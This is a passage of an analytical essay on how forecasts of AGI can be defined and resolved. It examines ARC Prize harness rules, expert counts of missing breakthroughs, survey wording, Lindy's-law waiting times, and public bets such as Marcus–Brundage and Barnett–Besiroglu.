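The general-purpose rule allows the sandbox because it contains nothing about mazes, even though everything the model puts into it is specific to one game. That seems right if the question is whether the model can adapt. That no longer holds if developers save the best tools from practice games and supply them at the start of the real test, because people have then chosen part of the solution. Requiring the workspace to start empty would prevent this.

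The notes-only rule draws a less natural line. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for its notes, such as "retract10 to2", to keep track of objects and plan sequences of moves. This notation is also a tool the model made for itself, but ARC Prize allows it because it is text that no computer runs. ARC Prize justifies the rule by saying that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness. But people do most difficult work with computers, so a forecast about AI that can do people's jobs should probably let the AI use them too.

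The Duke test suggests a practical way to decide whether a harness is general, which is to freeze the software and then try it on tasks its builders have never seen. If the score falls from 97% to zero, the high score came mostly from the builders' strategy. That test compared only two games, so a judge would want many more before relying on the size of a drop.

A resolution rule also has to name the harness, because ARC Prize added a second one less than six months after launch. Its results list shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July, from the official harness, and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, evidently from the adapter. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. If a question about when "ARC Prize's score" will pass 90% doesn't name the harness, it could resolve in September 2026 or still be open in December.

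### When scaffolding becomes training

Developers increasingly train models to do things that once required scaffolding. In 2022, a model needed a suitable prompt to write a chain of thought, and that prompt would count as scaffolding. Reasoning models now write one without being asked to. Greenblatt needed outside software to make GPT-4o try an idea, check it and start again, but a reasoning model can do some of that within one chain of thought.

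*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how developers can make this transfer deliberately. Frieder built agents around an open model and had them keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts as they played. A recorder saved exactly what the agents wrote and how probable each choice had been. Frieder could then use those records for reinforcement learning, so that good use of the files became part of the model's weights. One of the two selected entries for each contest used weights trained in this way. The model was not trained on the test games, but it had been trained for this kind of contest in this harness. To settle whether that is allowed, a ban on "task-specific fine-tuning" would need to specify how similar the training tasks may be to the test tasks.

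ARC Prize's submission rules encourage this kind of transfer. They cap the cost of running a system at $10,000 but don't limit spending on pretraining the models it uses. A developer who can either pay for a long search during the test or train a model to need less searching has a reason to choose training, because that spending doesn't count toward the cap.

Training a model to use a harness does not make the harness unnecessary. OpenAI says it trains its models with past reasoning retained and long conversations summarised. It could therefore argue that ARC Prize's standard harness removes something the model was designed to have, while ARC Prize can reply that a generally intelligent system should cope without it. GPT-6 Astra coped much better than GPT-5.6 Sol but still lost more than a third of its score. Frieder's agents likewise need somewhere to keep their files, however well they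 learn to use them.

This matters most for the second and third readings of Harth's prediction, which differ only in whether the model may have software around it. As developers train more of the useful behaviour into the weights, systems that would once have counted only under the third reading start to count under the second. If a model passes an AGI test in 2030 with just a file system and a program that summarises old messages, a judge who treats those tools as ordinary working conditions will say it passed on its own, while one who applies ARC Prize's standard harness will want it to pass again without them.

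## Counting breakthroughs

People who doubt that more scale, training or software will turn today's models into AGI often say how many discoveries are still missing. The best-known number comes from Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind for 16 years and recently became its chairman. According to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, he expected AGI to need "one or two more transformer-level breakthroughs" as well as scaling. He has also said it might need a handful, though fewer than five.

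Hassabis later became less sure that any more breakthroughs were needed. *Demis Hassabis AGI 框架与判断* (2026), a summary of two interviews from May 2026, reports that he gave even odds that one or two were necessary. He was almost certain that the final design would include pretraining, chains of thought and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kinds more likely. By October he had shortened his forecast for AGI from 3–5 years to 2–3 years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

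His list of what is missing has also changed. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes him in January as saying that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". A model that learns continually would keep updating its parameters from experience after release, whereas today's models stay fixed. He also wanted better memory and more efficient use of the context window, the text a model can consider at once. In May he added reasoning over long tasks. *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that at MIT on 3 December he named consistency, because models still get basic questions wrong, and originality, such as the ability to pose a conjecture like the Riemann hypothesis.

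These are missing abilities, and we can't infer from their number how many methods are missing. One method of learning from experience might provide both memory and long-term reasoning, while originality might require three separate inventions or just more of the same training.

The number of breakthroughs still needed also depends on the threshold for AGI. Hassabis wants a system with all the cognitive abilities of people, and heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* quotes him as adding, "And I mean all". *Position* (2026) cites a 2023 essay in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that models such as ChatGPT had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. By that standard, almost no further breakthroughs are needed.

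### Sceptics who disagree about what will survive

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks that language models will never reach humanlike intelligence and that AGI needs a completely different approach. According to Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten), LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning but will not be an LLM. Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else.

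LeCun and Hassabis could therefore both be right that AGI needs one more breakthrough and still disagree about the result. If developers reach AGI by adding continual learning to a language model, that would fit Hassabis's account and contradict LeCun's, but both would get the same score if their forecasts gave only the number of breakthroughs.

Thane Ruthenis gave a fuller prediction in March 2025, in *A Bear Case*. He expected that "none of the currently known avenues of capability advancement are sufficient" for AGI, and that LLMs would become useful tools but not autonomous innovators. He expected someone to eventually find a different approach, which might be a completely new combination of neural networks and symbolic reasoning or just "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture". He thought few insights were left to find and guessed that finding them would take 5 to 15 years. When a reader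 asked about the date, he said he had estimated the number and size of the new ideas needed, but he gave neither figure.

Ruthenis doubted that longer chains of thought would lead to AI solving mathematics, and wrote that if it happened, it "might invalidate the rest" of his predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist has since reported groundbreaking mathematical results from the company's models, so this condition matters more than it did in 2025. But Ruthenis never defined what would count as solving mathematics. He could also point out that he expected reinforcement learning to work best in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

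### What AAAI's respondents were judging

The most quoted evidence that experts expect scaling to fail is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers. In its March 2025 report, 76% of respondents considered "scaling up current AI approaches" "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

AAAI (2025) received 475 responses. About 20% of the respondents were students, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research. Respondents chose which of the report's topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the 76% comes from roughly 150 to 260 people interested enough in AGI to answer. The result is a reasonable guide to opinion among academics who care about the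 subject, but weak evidence of what the people who train the largest models think.

Those respondents could have understood "current AI approaches" in at least three ways. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* describes the question as one about adding computing power and data to current models, which is close to pure scaling. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) presents the result as doubt about large language models. Taken literally, the phrase covers everything AI researchers do, including logic-based systems and robots that learn by trial and error. Someone who thinks AGI will combine a language model with existing logic-based systems could answer "unlikely" under the first two readings and "likely" under the third.

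A second result suggests that respondents did not all choose the same reading. RTInsights reports that 84% thought neural networks alone were insufficient for AGI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 8% rejected neural networks alone but did not call scaling current approaches unlikely to work. Some may have counted symbolic methods as a current approach, though others may just have been undecided about scaling.

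The meaning of "current" was also changing. AAAI's panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, during which OpenAI released o1 and DeepSeek released R1. A respondent thinking of reinforcement learning on chains of thought was judging different methods from one thinking of GPT-4.

AAAI could have measured the effect of wording by giving different versions of the question to randomly chosen groups. Other surveys of AI researchers have done this, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that different framings produced substantially different answers. It also reports that in 2022 the median researcher expected a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, and that in a similar survey a year later, the date was 2047. Because opinion can change this fast, a figure from early 2025 may be a poor guide to what researchers think in December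 2026.

### A breakthrough the size of an agent loop

Some people who expect AGI soon agree that something is missing but think it is small. One LessWrong commenter argued that scaling existing methods could probably make an AI company's researchers as productive as if they worked ten times faster. The commenter wrote that fully automating the research would probably take "additional qualitatively different components", but that these might be no more of a breakthrough than putting a language model inside an agent loop. An agent loop is a short program that lets a model act, shows it the result and asks for the next action. *Position* likewise expects systems built from models, tools and other agents to reach AGI, and regards scaling a single model as useful but subject to diminishing returns.

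Another user objected that AI progress depends mainly on choosing the right idea and trying it in a very large experiment. The user argued that cheap, fast AI engineers would not choose better ideas and would compete with the experiments for the same chips, so they might double the pace of research but not multiply it by ten. The first commenter replied that most of the work is engineering, which includes making experiments cheaper. The two disagreed about what holds research back, which a company could measure by giving some teams many more AI engineers but no extra compute for experiments.

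Their disagreement about breakthroughs is harder to test, because Ruthenis's "slight tweak" and the first commenter's missing component could be the same invention. If a lab reached AGI in 2029 by adding a simple memory to a language model, Ruthenis could fairly say that known methods had not been enough, and the commenter that no real breakthrough had been necessary.

### Alexander's waiting times

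In May 2026 Alexander argued that the need for a new paradigm would not necessarily put AGI far in the future. He listed the landmark discoveries behind today's LLMs and asked how long the next one might take, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If T years have passed since the last discovery of a certain size, then

chance of still waiting after t more years = T / (T + t)

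The formula follows from assuming that today is a random moment in the gap between two discoveries, so the share of the gap that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the wait lasts more than another t years, the whole gap is longer than T + t years, and the T years already past make up less than T / (T + t) of it. The probability of that is T / (T + t).

If T years have passed since the last advance of a given size, the chance of still waiting for the next one falls to three-quarters after another T/3 years and to one half after another T years. The transformer appeared nine years ago, in 2017, so the median wait for an advance of that size is nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five. Alexander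 concluded that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should still give a 25% chance that someone will find it within three to five years, which is about when many believers in LLMs expect AGI.

The same formula gives very different answers for other entries on his list.

| Last advance of the required size | Years since | 25% chance of the next within | Median wait | Chance within four years |
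|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 6% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 20% |
| Transformer and LLM, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 31% |
| RLHF and chatbots, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 50% |
| Chain of thought and test-time compute, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 67% |

Alexander used the 2017 entry because critics such as LeCun and Marcus think the field went wrong at that point. But ARC Prize's founders have compared chain-of-thought reasoning to the transformer. If they are right, the last transformer-sized advance came in 2024, and the median wait for another is two years instead of nine.

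Alexander also dates the breakthroughs inconsistently, using publication for the transformer but the products that made them famous for RLHF and chain of thought. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published the basic method of RLHF in 2017, and the STaR paper on chain-of-thought training came out in March 2022. By publication date, the latest entry is four years old, which doubles its median wait from two years to four.

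A larger gap in the argument is that the next big advance may not be the one AGI needs. Suppose advances arrive at random, at a steady but unknown rate, which is one model that leads to the same formula. If each transformer-sized advance has a 50% chance of being the one AGI needs, the median wait doubles to 18 years and the 25th percentile doubles to six.

Needing two advances instead of one makes an even bigger difference. In the same model, the chance of getting at least two within t years is (t / (T + t))². For transformer-sized advances, this chance reaches 25% after nine years and 50% after about 22. Hassabis's "one or two" could therefore mean a median wait of nine years if one advance is needed, or about 22 if two are.

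His short timeline is still compatible with his count, because in May he gave even odds that no further breakthrough was needed. Suppose that otherwise exactly one is needed, and that Alexander's 25% chance of a breakthrough within three years applies to it. Then the probability that the necessary methods will exist within three years is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about 63%. This ignores the time needed to build the system.

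### Low-hanging fruit and slow adoption

Alexander considered the objection that researchers find the easiest discoveries first, so the next one should take longer. He replied that fields also gain researchers, which in practice keeps the time between advances roughly constant. He expected AI to progress faster than Lindy's law implies because the field has gained researchers unusually fast and AI systems will soon contribute as well.

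The gaps between entries on Alexander's list from 1967 onwards are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, but this is weak evidence that discovery is getting faster. The 43-year gap is partly a result of what he left out. Adding backpropagation, which became popular in 1986, and LSTMs, which date from 1997, splits it into gaps of 19, 11 and 13 years. People also tend to remember only the biggest discoveries of past decades, while recent ones get onto a list before anyone knows how important they will be. If large experiments are the bottleneck, as the LessWrong user argued, the number of researchers may also matter less than Alexander assumes.

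If advances arrive at a constant rate, Lindy's law is the wrong formula, because the time since the last advance doesn't affect the expected wait for the next. Alexander's list has three entries in the 16 years after 2010, or one every 5.3 years. At that rate, the median wait for another entry of any size is about 3.7 years.

The other objection Alexander considered is that a new method takes years to have its full effect, since ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer. He replied that companies spent most of that time scaling up and now have the compute. A lab that believed in a new paradigm in 2030 could quickly use it to train a model the size of a human brain.

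Reasoning models support this reply in part. DeepSeek published R1 only four months after OpenAI previewed o1, so a rival can follow quickly once it knows a method works. The speaker in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* took o1 as evidence that the leading labs are willing to innovate when returns from their existing paradigm diminish. However, o1 came two and a half years after the STaR paper, and more chips alone would not have removed that delay, because base models first had to become good enough. OpenAI also built o1 on an ordinary pretrained transformer. A new architecture would require a new pretraining run, and probably new software to make it efficient on chips designed with transformers in mind.

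Commenters on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, disagreed about whether continual learning would count as a breakthrough. One cited an argument by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes that reinforcement learning cannot turn a model trained by imitation into a continual learner. Developers would have to train a continual learner differently from the start, so adoption could be slow. Another thought the obstacle was mostly economic, because companies release new models every few months and a customer whose copy had learned on the job would have to start again after each upgrade. If that is right, companies have chosen not to sell continual learning yet, and an AGI that used it might not need a breakthrough.

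Alexander also made an argument that fits badly with his use of Lindy's law. He expects labs to avoid new paradigms while scaling still works. If scaling stops working, he predicts a few months of confusion while labs try proposals they already have "lying around", and then further progress. If he is right, the date of the next paradigm depends on when scaling stalls, and the nine years since the transformer are weak evidence of when it will arrive. The successful proposal might also come from an old paper, which would again raise the question of what counts as a known technique.

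### Five tests for a breakthrough

A forecaster could define a breakthrough by its size, its effect on scaling, its novelty, its necessity or its reputation. We can see how much the choice matters by applying each definition to four methods developers have already used: the transformer, Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between parameters and text, RLHF, and training on chains of thought.

Suppose a breakthrough must cut the compute needed for the same performance at least tenfold. The transformer qualifies, since it cut compute by an estimated 77-fold compared with LSTMs at 2017's compute levels, but Chinchilla's rule doesn't, since it saved only 3.7-fold. Whether RLHF qualifies depends on how performance is measured. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, but RLHF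 does not make a model better at predicting ordinary text. Chain-of-thought training also improves performance much more on some measures than on others. It raised the score of DeepSeek's model on a mathematics contest from about 40% to 71%, a gain of 1.3 in log-odds. If log-odds rose with compute at the rate Mertens and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro, the same gain would take about 44 times as much compute, though the rate for a mathematics contest could be quite different.

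A size threshold also misses progress made in small steps. In one public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, participants cut the time 15-fold with 21 separate changes. Each change sped up training by about 14% on average, so it may be that none met the threshold alone, although together they would.

A forecaster could instead require that a method change how gains grow with scale. The transformer and Chinchilla's rule both save more compute at larger scales. Chain-of-thought training arguably qualifies too, because it let developers also scale reinforcement learning and inference. There is no similar evidence for RLHF. This test excludes small tricks, but it counts Chinchilla's rule, which is not a new kind of model or training.

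Novelty is easier to check, because the judge can ask whether the method was in the literature one year before its best-known early use. Nobody had published a network that relied on attention in the way the transformer does, and the public rule before Chinchilla was different, so both were new. RLHF was already public a year before ChatGPT, and so were the main parts of chain-of-thought training a year before o1. This test doesn't measure importance, so thousands of unpublished ideas would pass it even though most are useless.

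Necessity is closest to what people mean when they say that AGI *needs* a breakthrough. To test it, researchers would remove the method and see whether they could still get the same result within a set compute budget. An LSTM would need an estimated 352 times as much compute to match a typical notable model of 2023, so the transformer was necessary if the budget is 100 times the original compute, but not if it is 1,000 times. The LSTM would have needed about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the estimate for GPT-5. If the extrapolation holds, a rich company could have reached that level of ability without the transformer by 2025.

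The last option is to ask experts. Alexander's list, one example of an expert-style judgment, includes the transformer, RLHF and chain of thought but leaves out Chinchilla.

| Test | Transformer | Chinchilla's rule | RLHF | Chain-of-thought training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves at least tenfold compute | Yes | No | Yes by users' preferences, no by loss | Probably, on contest mathematics |
| Gains grow with scale | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Arguably |
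| Unpublished a year earlier | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Result would cost over 100 times more without it | Yes, for a typical 2023 model | No | Probably not | No, on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles |
| On Alexander's list | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The fourth-row entry for chain-of-thought training is based on the estimate for GPT-4o with a program checker, so it may not apply to tasks without an automatic check.

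Depending on the test, these four methods include one, two or three breakthroughs. Someone who says that AGI needs "one or two more" could therefore be predicting anything from an advance as big as the transformer to a couple of improvements like those of 2022. The transformer is the only method that passes all five tests, so Hassabis's phrase "transformer-level" makes his claim much stronger than the number alone would. If AGI arrived through continual learning that used a published algorithm, the method would fail the novelty test, and a strict judge would have to conclude that no transformer-level breakthrough had occurred.

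### A market that relies on expert statements

The Manifold market on whether transformers are the last technology needed before AGI has four outcomes, rather than a simple yes or no, to separate the possible kinds of breakthrough.

| Outcome | Price |
|---|---|
| Transformers are enough | 7% |
| Breakthroughs add to transformers | 50% |
| A large foundation model that is not a transformer | 5% |
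| A paradigm shift, such as JEPA | 38% |

LeCun favours JEPA, a design in which a network predicts an abstract description of what comes next instead of the exact words or pixels. The market's outcomes distinguish his view from Hassabis's, which a simple count of breakthroughs cannot do. Its prices are an unreliable forecast, however, because only nine people had traded, with a total volume of 127 units of play money.

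The market's creator used AI-generated resolution criteria and marked them "low weight". The criteria describe a "yes" and a "no", although the market has four outcomes, and include no rule for the case where AGI has not arrived by 2030. The accepted evidence is mainly published research, developments at the major labs, and leading researchers' statements about which technologies AGI required.

Leading researchers already disagree about this. Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models before leaving the company, thinks transformers are "pretty clearly not" the last technology. Hassabis expects large foundation models to be a key part of AGI, and LeCun does not. After AGI arrives, each could describe the same system in a way that fits his earlier view. If it is a transformer that updates some of its parameters while it works, one expert could call that ordinary fine-tuning, favouring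 the 7% outcome, and another could call it the missing breakthrough, favouring the 50% one. ARC Prize's founders changed their description of o1 in less than six weeks, though its score stayed the same.

Experts outside the successful company may also not know how it built the system, and even those inside may not know which methods were necessary. The creator could reduce these problems by choosing a panel now and giving it a narrower question, such as whether the company could have built the system without any important method published after 2026, using up to 100 times as much compute. The panel's answer would still be an estimate, but its members would all be answering the same question.

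## Deciding when AGI has arrived: task lists and judges

People who agree on how a company built its system may still disagree about whether the system is AGI, and some forecasters don't define the term. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his forecasts every year, and judged that two of the previous ten were right, five partly right and three wrong. But Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that he did not define AGI. Lee compares this with LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, which defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median date is 2050. Without Benaich's definition, nobody can tell how much of the 23-year gap reflects a disagreement about AI rather than about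 what counts as AGI.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus has often used lists of tasks to define AGI. In response to Elon Musk's optimism about AI, Marcus (2022) drafted a $100,000 bet in which AI would have to pass three of five tests. On 30 December 2024, he and Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI that October, agreed on a longer list.

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, gives the terms of their bet. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both men pledged to donate their sums whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charities. The odds make sense for Brundage if he has at least a 91% chance of winning (20,000 / 22,000). In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus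 question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

| What AI must do | What the judges have to decide |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including the jokes | How many films to try, and which mistakes matter |
| Answer questions about a new novel | What an ordinary reader would have understood |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | Whether they are as good as the New York Times's |
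| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Which games to use, and what the basics are |
| Write legal briefs without inventing cases | Whether the briefs are persuasive |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | How hard to look for bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction | Literary quality |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Dramatic quality |
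| Make Nobel-calibre, paradigm-shifting discoveries | Importance, and what counts as science |
| Turn written proofs into a form that a computer can check | Which papers to use |

The bettors regarded four of the tasks as normal for ordinary adults, two as expert work, and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. For Brundage to win, AI must pass eight tasks, including at least two of the hardest four. Even if one of those is the proof task, the other must be a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery. One reader objected that these three go beyond AGI and that the terms favored Marcus. Marcus could therefore win even if AI had met many of the usual definitions of AGI.

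A panel that both men approve will decide, with broad discretion and months to deliberate if necessary. Its members are supposed to judge what is technically feasible, so a task can count even if nobody has tried it. They may assume a budget of about $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of effort per task. That is generous for adapting a system to write obituaries in general, but absurdly large for writing a single obituary. The AI can't be ten completely separate systems, and no system can be built entirely for one task, though some tailoring is fine. The judges can also rule on how general the systems are, which leads to the same arguments as ARC Prize's "general purpose" rule for harnesses.

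### The ten tasks in December 2026

The bettors softened the proof task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. The original version covered "arbitrary" proofs from the literature. The new one requires AI to convert every proof in 20 papers from different areas of mathematics into a form a computer can check. The papers may rely only on results that libraries of computer-checked mathematics already contain, or that the AI can reach by reading at most N more pages. The bettors left N to be announced.

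AI agents have since done much larger jobs. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, Axiom Math reports that its agents took 24 days to write a complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. The Fermat project took about two weeks of one person's time, well within the bet's limit on labour. Axiom's project would also be within the limit if no more than about three people worked on it full-time.

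Neither project ran the test in the bet, because the companies chose the theorems and the judges will want 20 papers that the developers did not choose. A system that succeeds on 95% of papers has a 36% chance of getting all 20 right (0.95²⁰). Published proofs also contain mistakes, and Axiom's agents found some, mostly minor. If a paper in the sample had a serious gap, the AI would have to repair the proof as well as translate it, and the judges would have to decide whether a failure should count. Still, AI now looks very likely to pass this task by the deadline.

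The discovery task is harder to judge. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Two months later Anthropic published a counterexample, found by one of its models, that settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem. These results could persuade a panel that AI can make top-calibre discoveries with little human help. But there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the task specifies "scientific discoveries", so a panel could reasonably rule either way. Its ruling could decide the bet, because literary quality may be even harder for Brundage to establish.

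Ajeya Cotra found a similar ambiguity in August 2026, when she scored her forecasts for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had given AI a 20% chance of writing, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal could publish. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her that the agents could not explain the research well enough to write the paper. She called the forecast ambiguous, though "beaten in spirit".

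Her review is also relevant to the video-game task. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, and in June Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play. Neither game is new, and neither result shows that AI can learn a new game within minutes or hours. In the card game Slay the Spire 2, agents with a highly specialised harness won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one. A judge who only wants the basics might accept the result at the lowest difficulty. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score with the Provider Adapter is better evidence of quick learning because the benchmark's games have no instructions, but they are much simpler than most commercial games.

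AI looks weaker at writing. In August, Cotra still described AI agents' writing as poor, which makes success on the obituaries, as well as the books and screenplays, less likely. The coding task is hard to judge because it requires "bug-free" code. A reader of Astral Codex Ten noted that people cannot consistently write 10,000 lines without bugs either, so a judge who took the term literally would hold AI to a higher standard than expert programmers.

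Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. *2025 in AI predictions*, a LessWrong review of forecasts, rates this prediction correct and says AI could perhaps pass the reading task. It also quotes Brundage as expecting something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027. Anadolu Agency's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü* reports that Marcus was still skeptical in December 2026, when he told a conference in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027, because current systems lack reliability and deep understanding.

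The bet does not test Marcus's views about method. He expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else, and such a system could win the bet for Brundage. The Fermat project already combined language models with a conventional proof checker. Marcus could lose his $2,000 and still argue that he was right about why scaling is not enough.

### A bet conceded almost three years early

An older bet shows how a list of more measurable items can go wrong. In April 2022 an online post estimated a more than 30% chance that AI was three to seven years from "extremely dangerous levels of capability". Matthew Barnett and the economist Tamay Besiroglu thought this estimate was much too high. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and bet at even odds that at most one would occur by 1 January 2026. They also offered a version with a 2030 deadline,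 in which the other side would risk three dollars to win one.

Two people took the bet, including Nathan Helm-Burger, who later accepted Harth's wager of reputation points. By November 2022 Barnett expected to lose. He conceded in March 2023, and Besiroglu conceded in December. In a retrospective, Barnett found fault with almost all of his milestones.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
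| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing gets 25%, so 80% does not show great skill |
| One training run with over 10³⁰ FLOP, or $1 billion of computing hardware at cloud prices | The existing trend would reach this in time |
| Over 90% on the MATH problem set, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need little insight |
| Over 80% on APPS competition programming, at the first attempt | Wrong programs could pass the tests |
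| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than he had thought |
| A robot that reliably unloads a dishwasher at near-human speed | Probably still a good choice |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further in a lifetime |

On Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett gave two reasons for the failure. His timelines had been too long, and he had not noticed that he would lose if past trends merely continued. The MATH problems illustrate the second reason. When he chose them, the best score was 6.9%, which made them look very hard, but that score came from a version of GPT-2, and nobody had fine-tuned a larger model on the problems.

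The structure of the bet also worked against him, because he had to be right that at most one of the seven milestones would be met. If each had a 30% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least two would be 1 − 0.7⁷ − 7 × 0.3 × 0.7⁶, or 67%, so someone could think every milestone unlikely and still expect to lose. The milestones were not really independent, because general progress in AI helps with most of them, but his claim was still much bolder than it looked.

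Barnett conceded the bet based on a forecast, before it was clear that any two milestones had occurred. For example, GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but he doubted that it had passed 80% on all 57 subjects. He said that even if he won, it would probably be on a technicality. Many bettors are less generous, and Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes people who lose bets they were essentially right about because of the small print. Barnett's concession turned out to be sound. A commenter later observed that the benchmark and mathematics milestones had all been met, while the robot and self-driving car milestones had not.

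It is less clear what the loss showed about AGI. One critic pointed out that a person who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance had no reason to take an even bet, let alone one that required 75% confidence. Barnett replied that the milestones fell far short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should consider them much more likely than that. But the original poster had imagined an AI that was extraordinarily skilled at software and understood little about the physical world. Such an AI could be dangerous without being able to drive or wash dishes, and the poster thought it was likely to reach only the MMLU and APPS milestones.

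After conceding the bet, Barnett wrote that his median date for AI that does very well on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over the previous two years. His median for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. A reader thought he should now accept that dangerous AI was likely by 2029. Barnett disagreed, partly because regulation or war could delay the effects of very capable software. Both sides accepted the result of the bet, but their dates for what it was meant to be a proxy for still differed by nearly two decades.

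Only the compute milestone was about scale, and a company could have met it with a huge model that turned out to be useless. The other milestones allowed any method.

### Metaculus's two finish lines

Barnett also wrote one of the best-known forecasting questions about AGI, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). It sets a stricter standard than an earlier Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI. Manifold's question of the same name copies Barnett's criteria in full.

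| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test good enough for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and language | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | 75% on every MMLU subject and 90% on average |
| Mathematics or code | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages | 90% on APPS interview problems, at the first attempt |
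| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions |
| Estimate in October 2025 | 15 August 2027 | October 2033 |
| Estimate on 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

In a Turing test, a computer tries to pass as a person in conversation. In the adversarial version, the judges are told to do their best to identify the computer.

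By 6 December 2026, the estimate on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* had moved earlier again, to 15 April 2030. Forecasters had brought the date for this stricter question forward by about three and a half years in 14 months. Over the first year of that period, the date for weakly general AI moved almost three weeks later, even though AI was improving quickly. One likely reason is that the weaker question now depends on whether anyone runs the right tests. In October, Metaculus' range for that question began on 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some forecasters may have thought that a suitable system existed but nobody had certified it, though others may not have updated their forecasts.

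Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four weaker criteria as met, leaving only the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. He credited GPT-3 with the pronoun puzzles, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test. But the question requires one unified system to meet all four criteria. GPT-4.5 could probably have passed the tests credited to its predecessors, but a strict judge would want a demonstration. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* had bet against success because of Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified system" rule.

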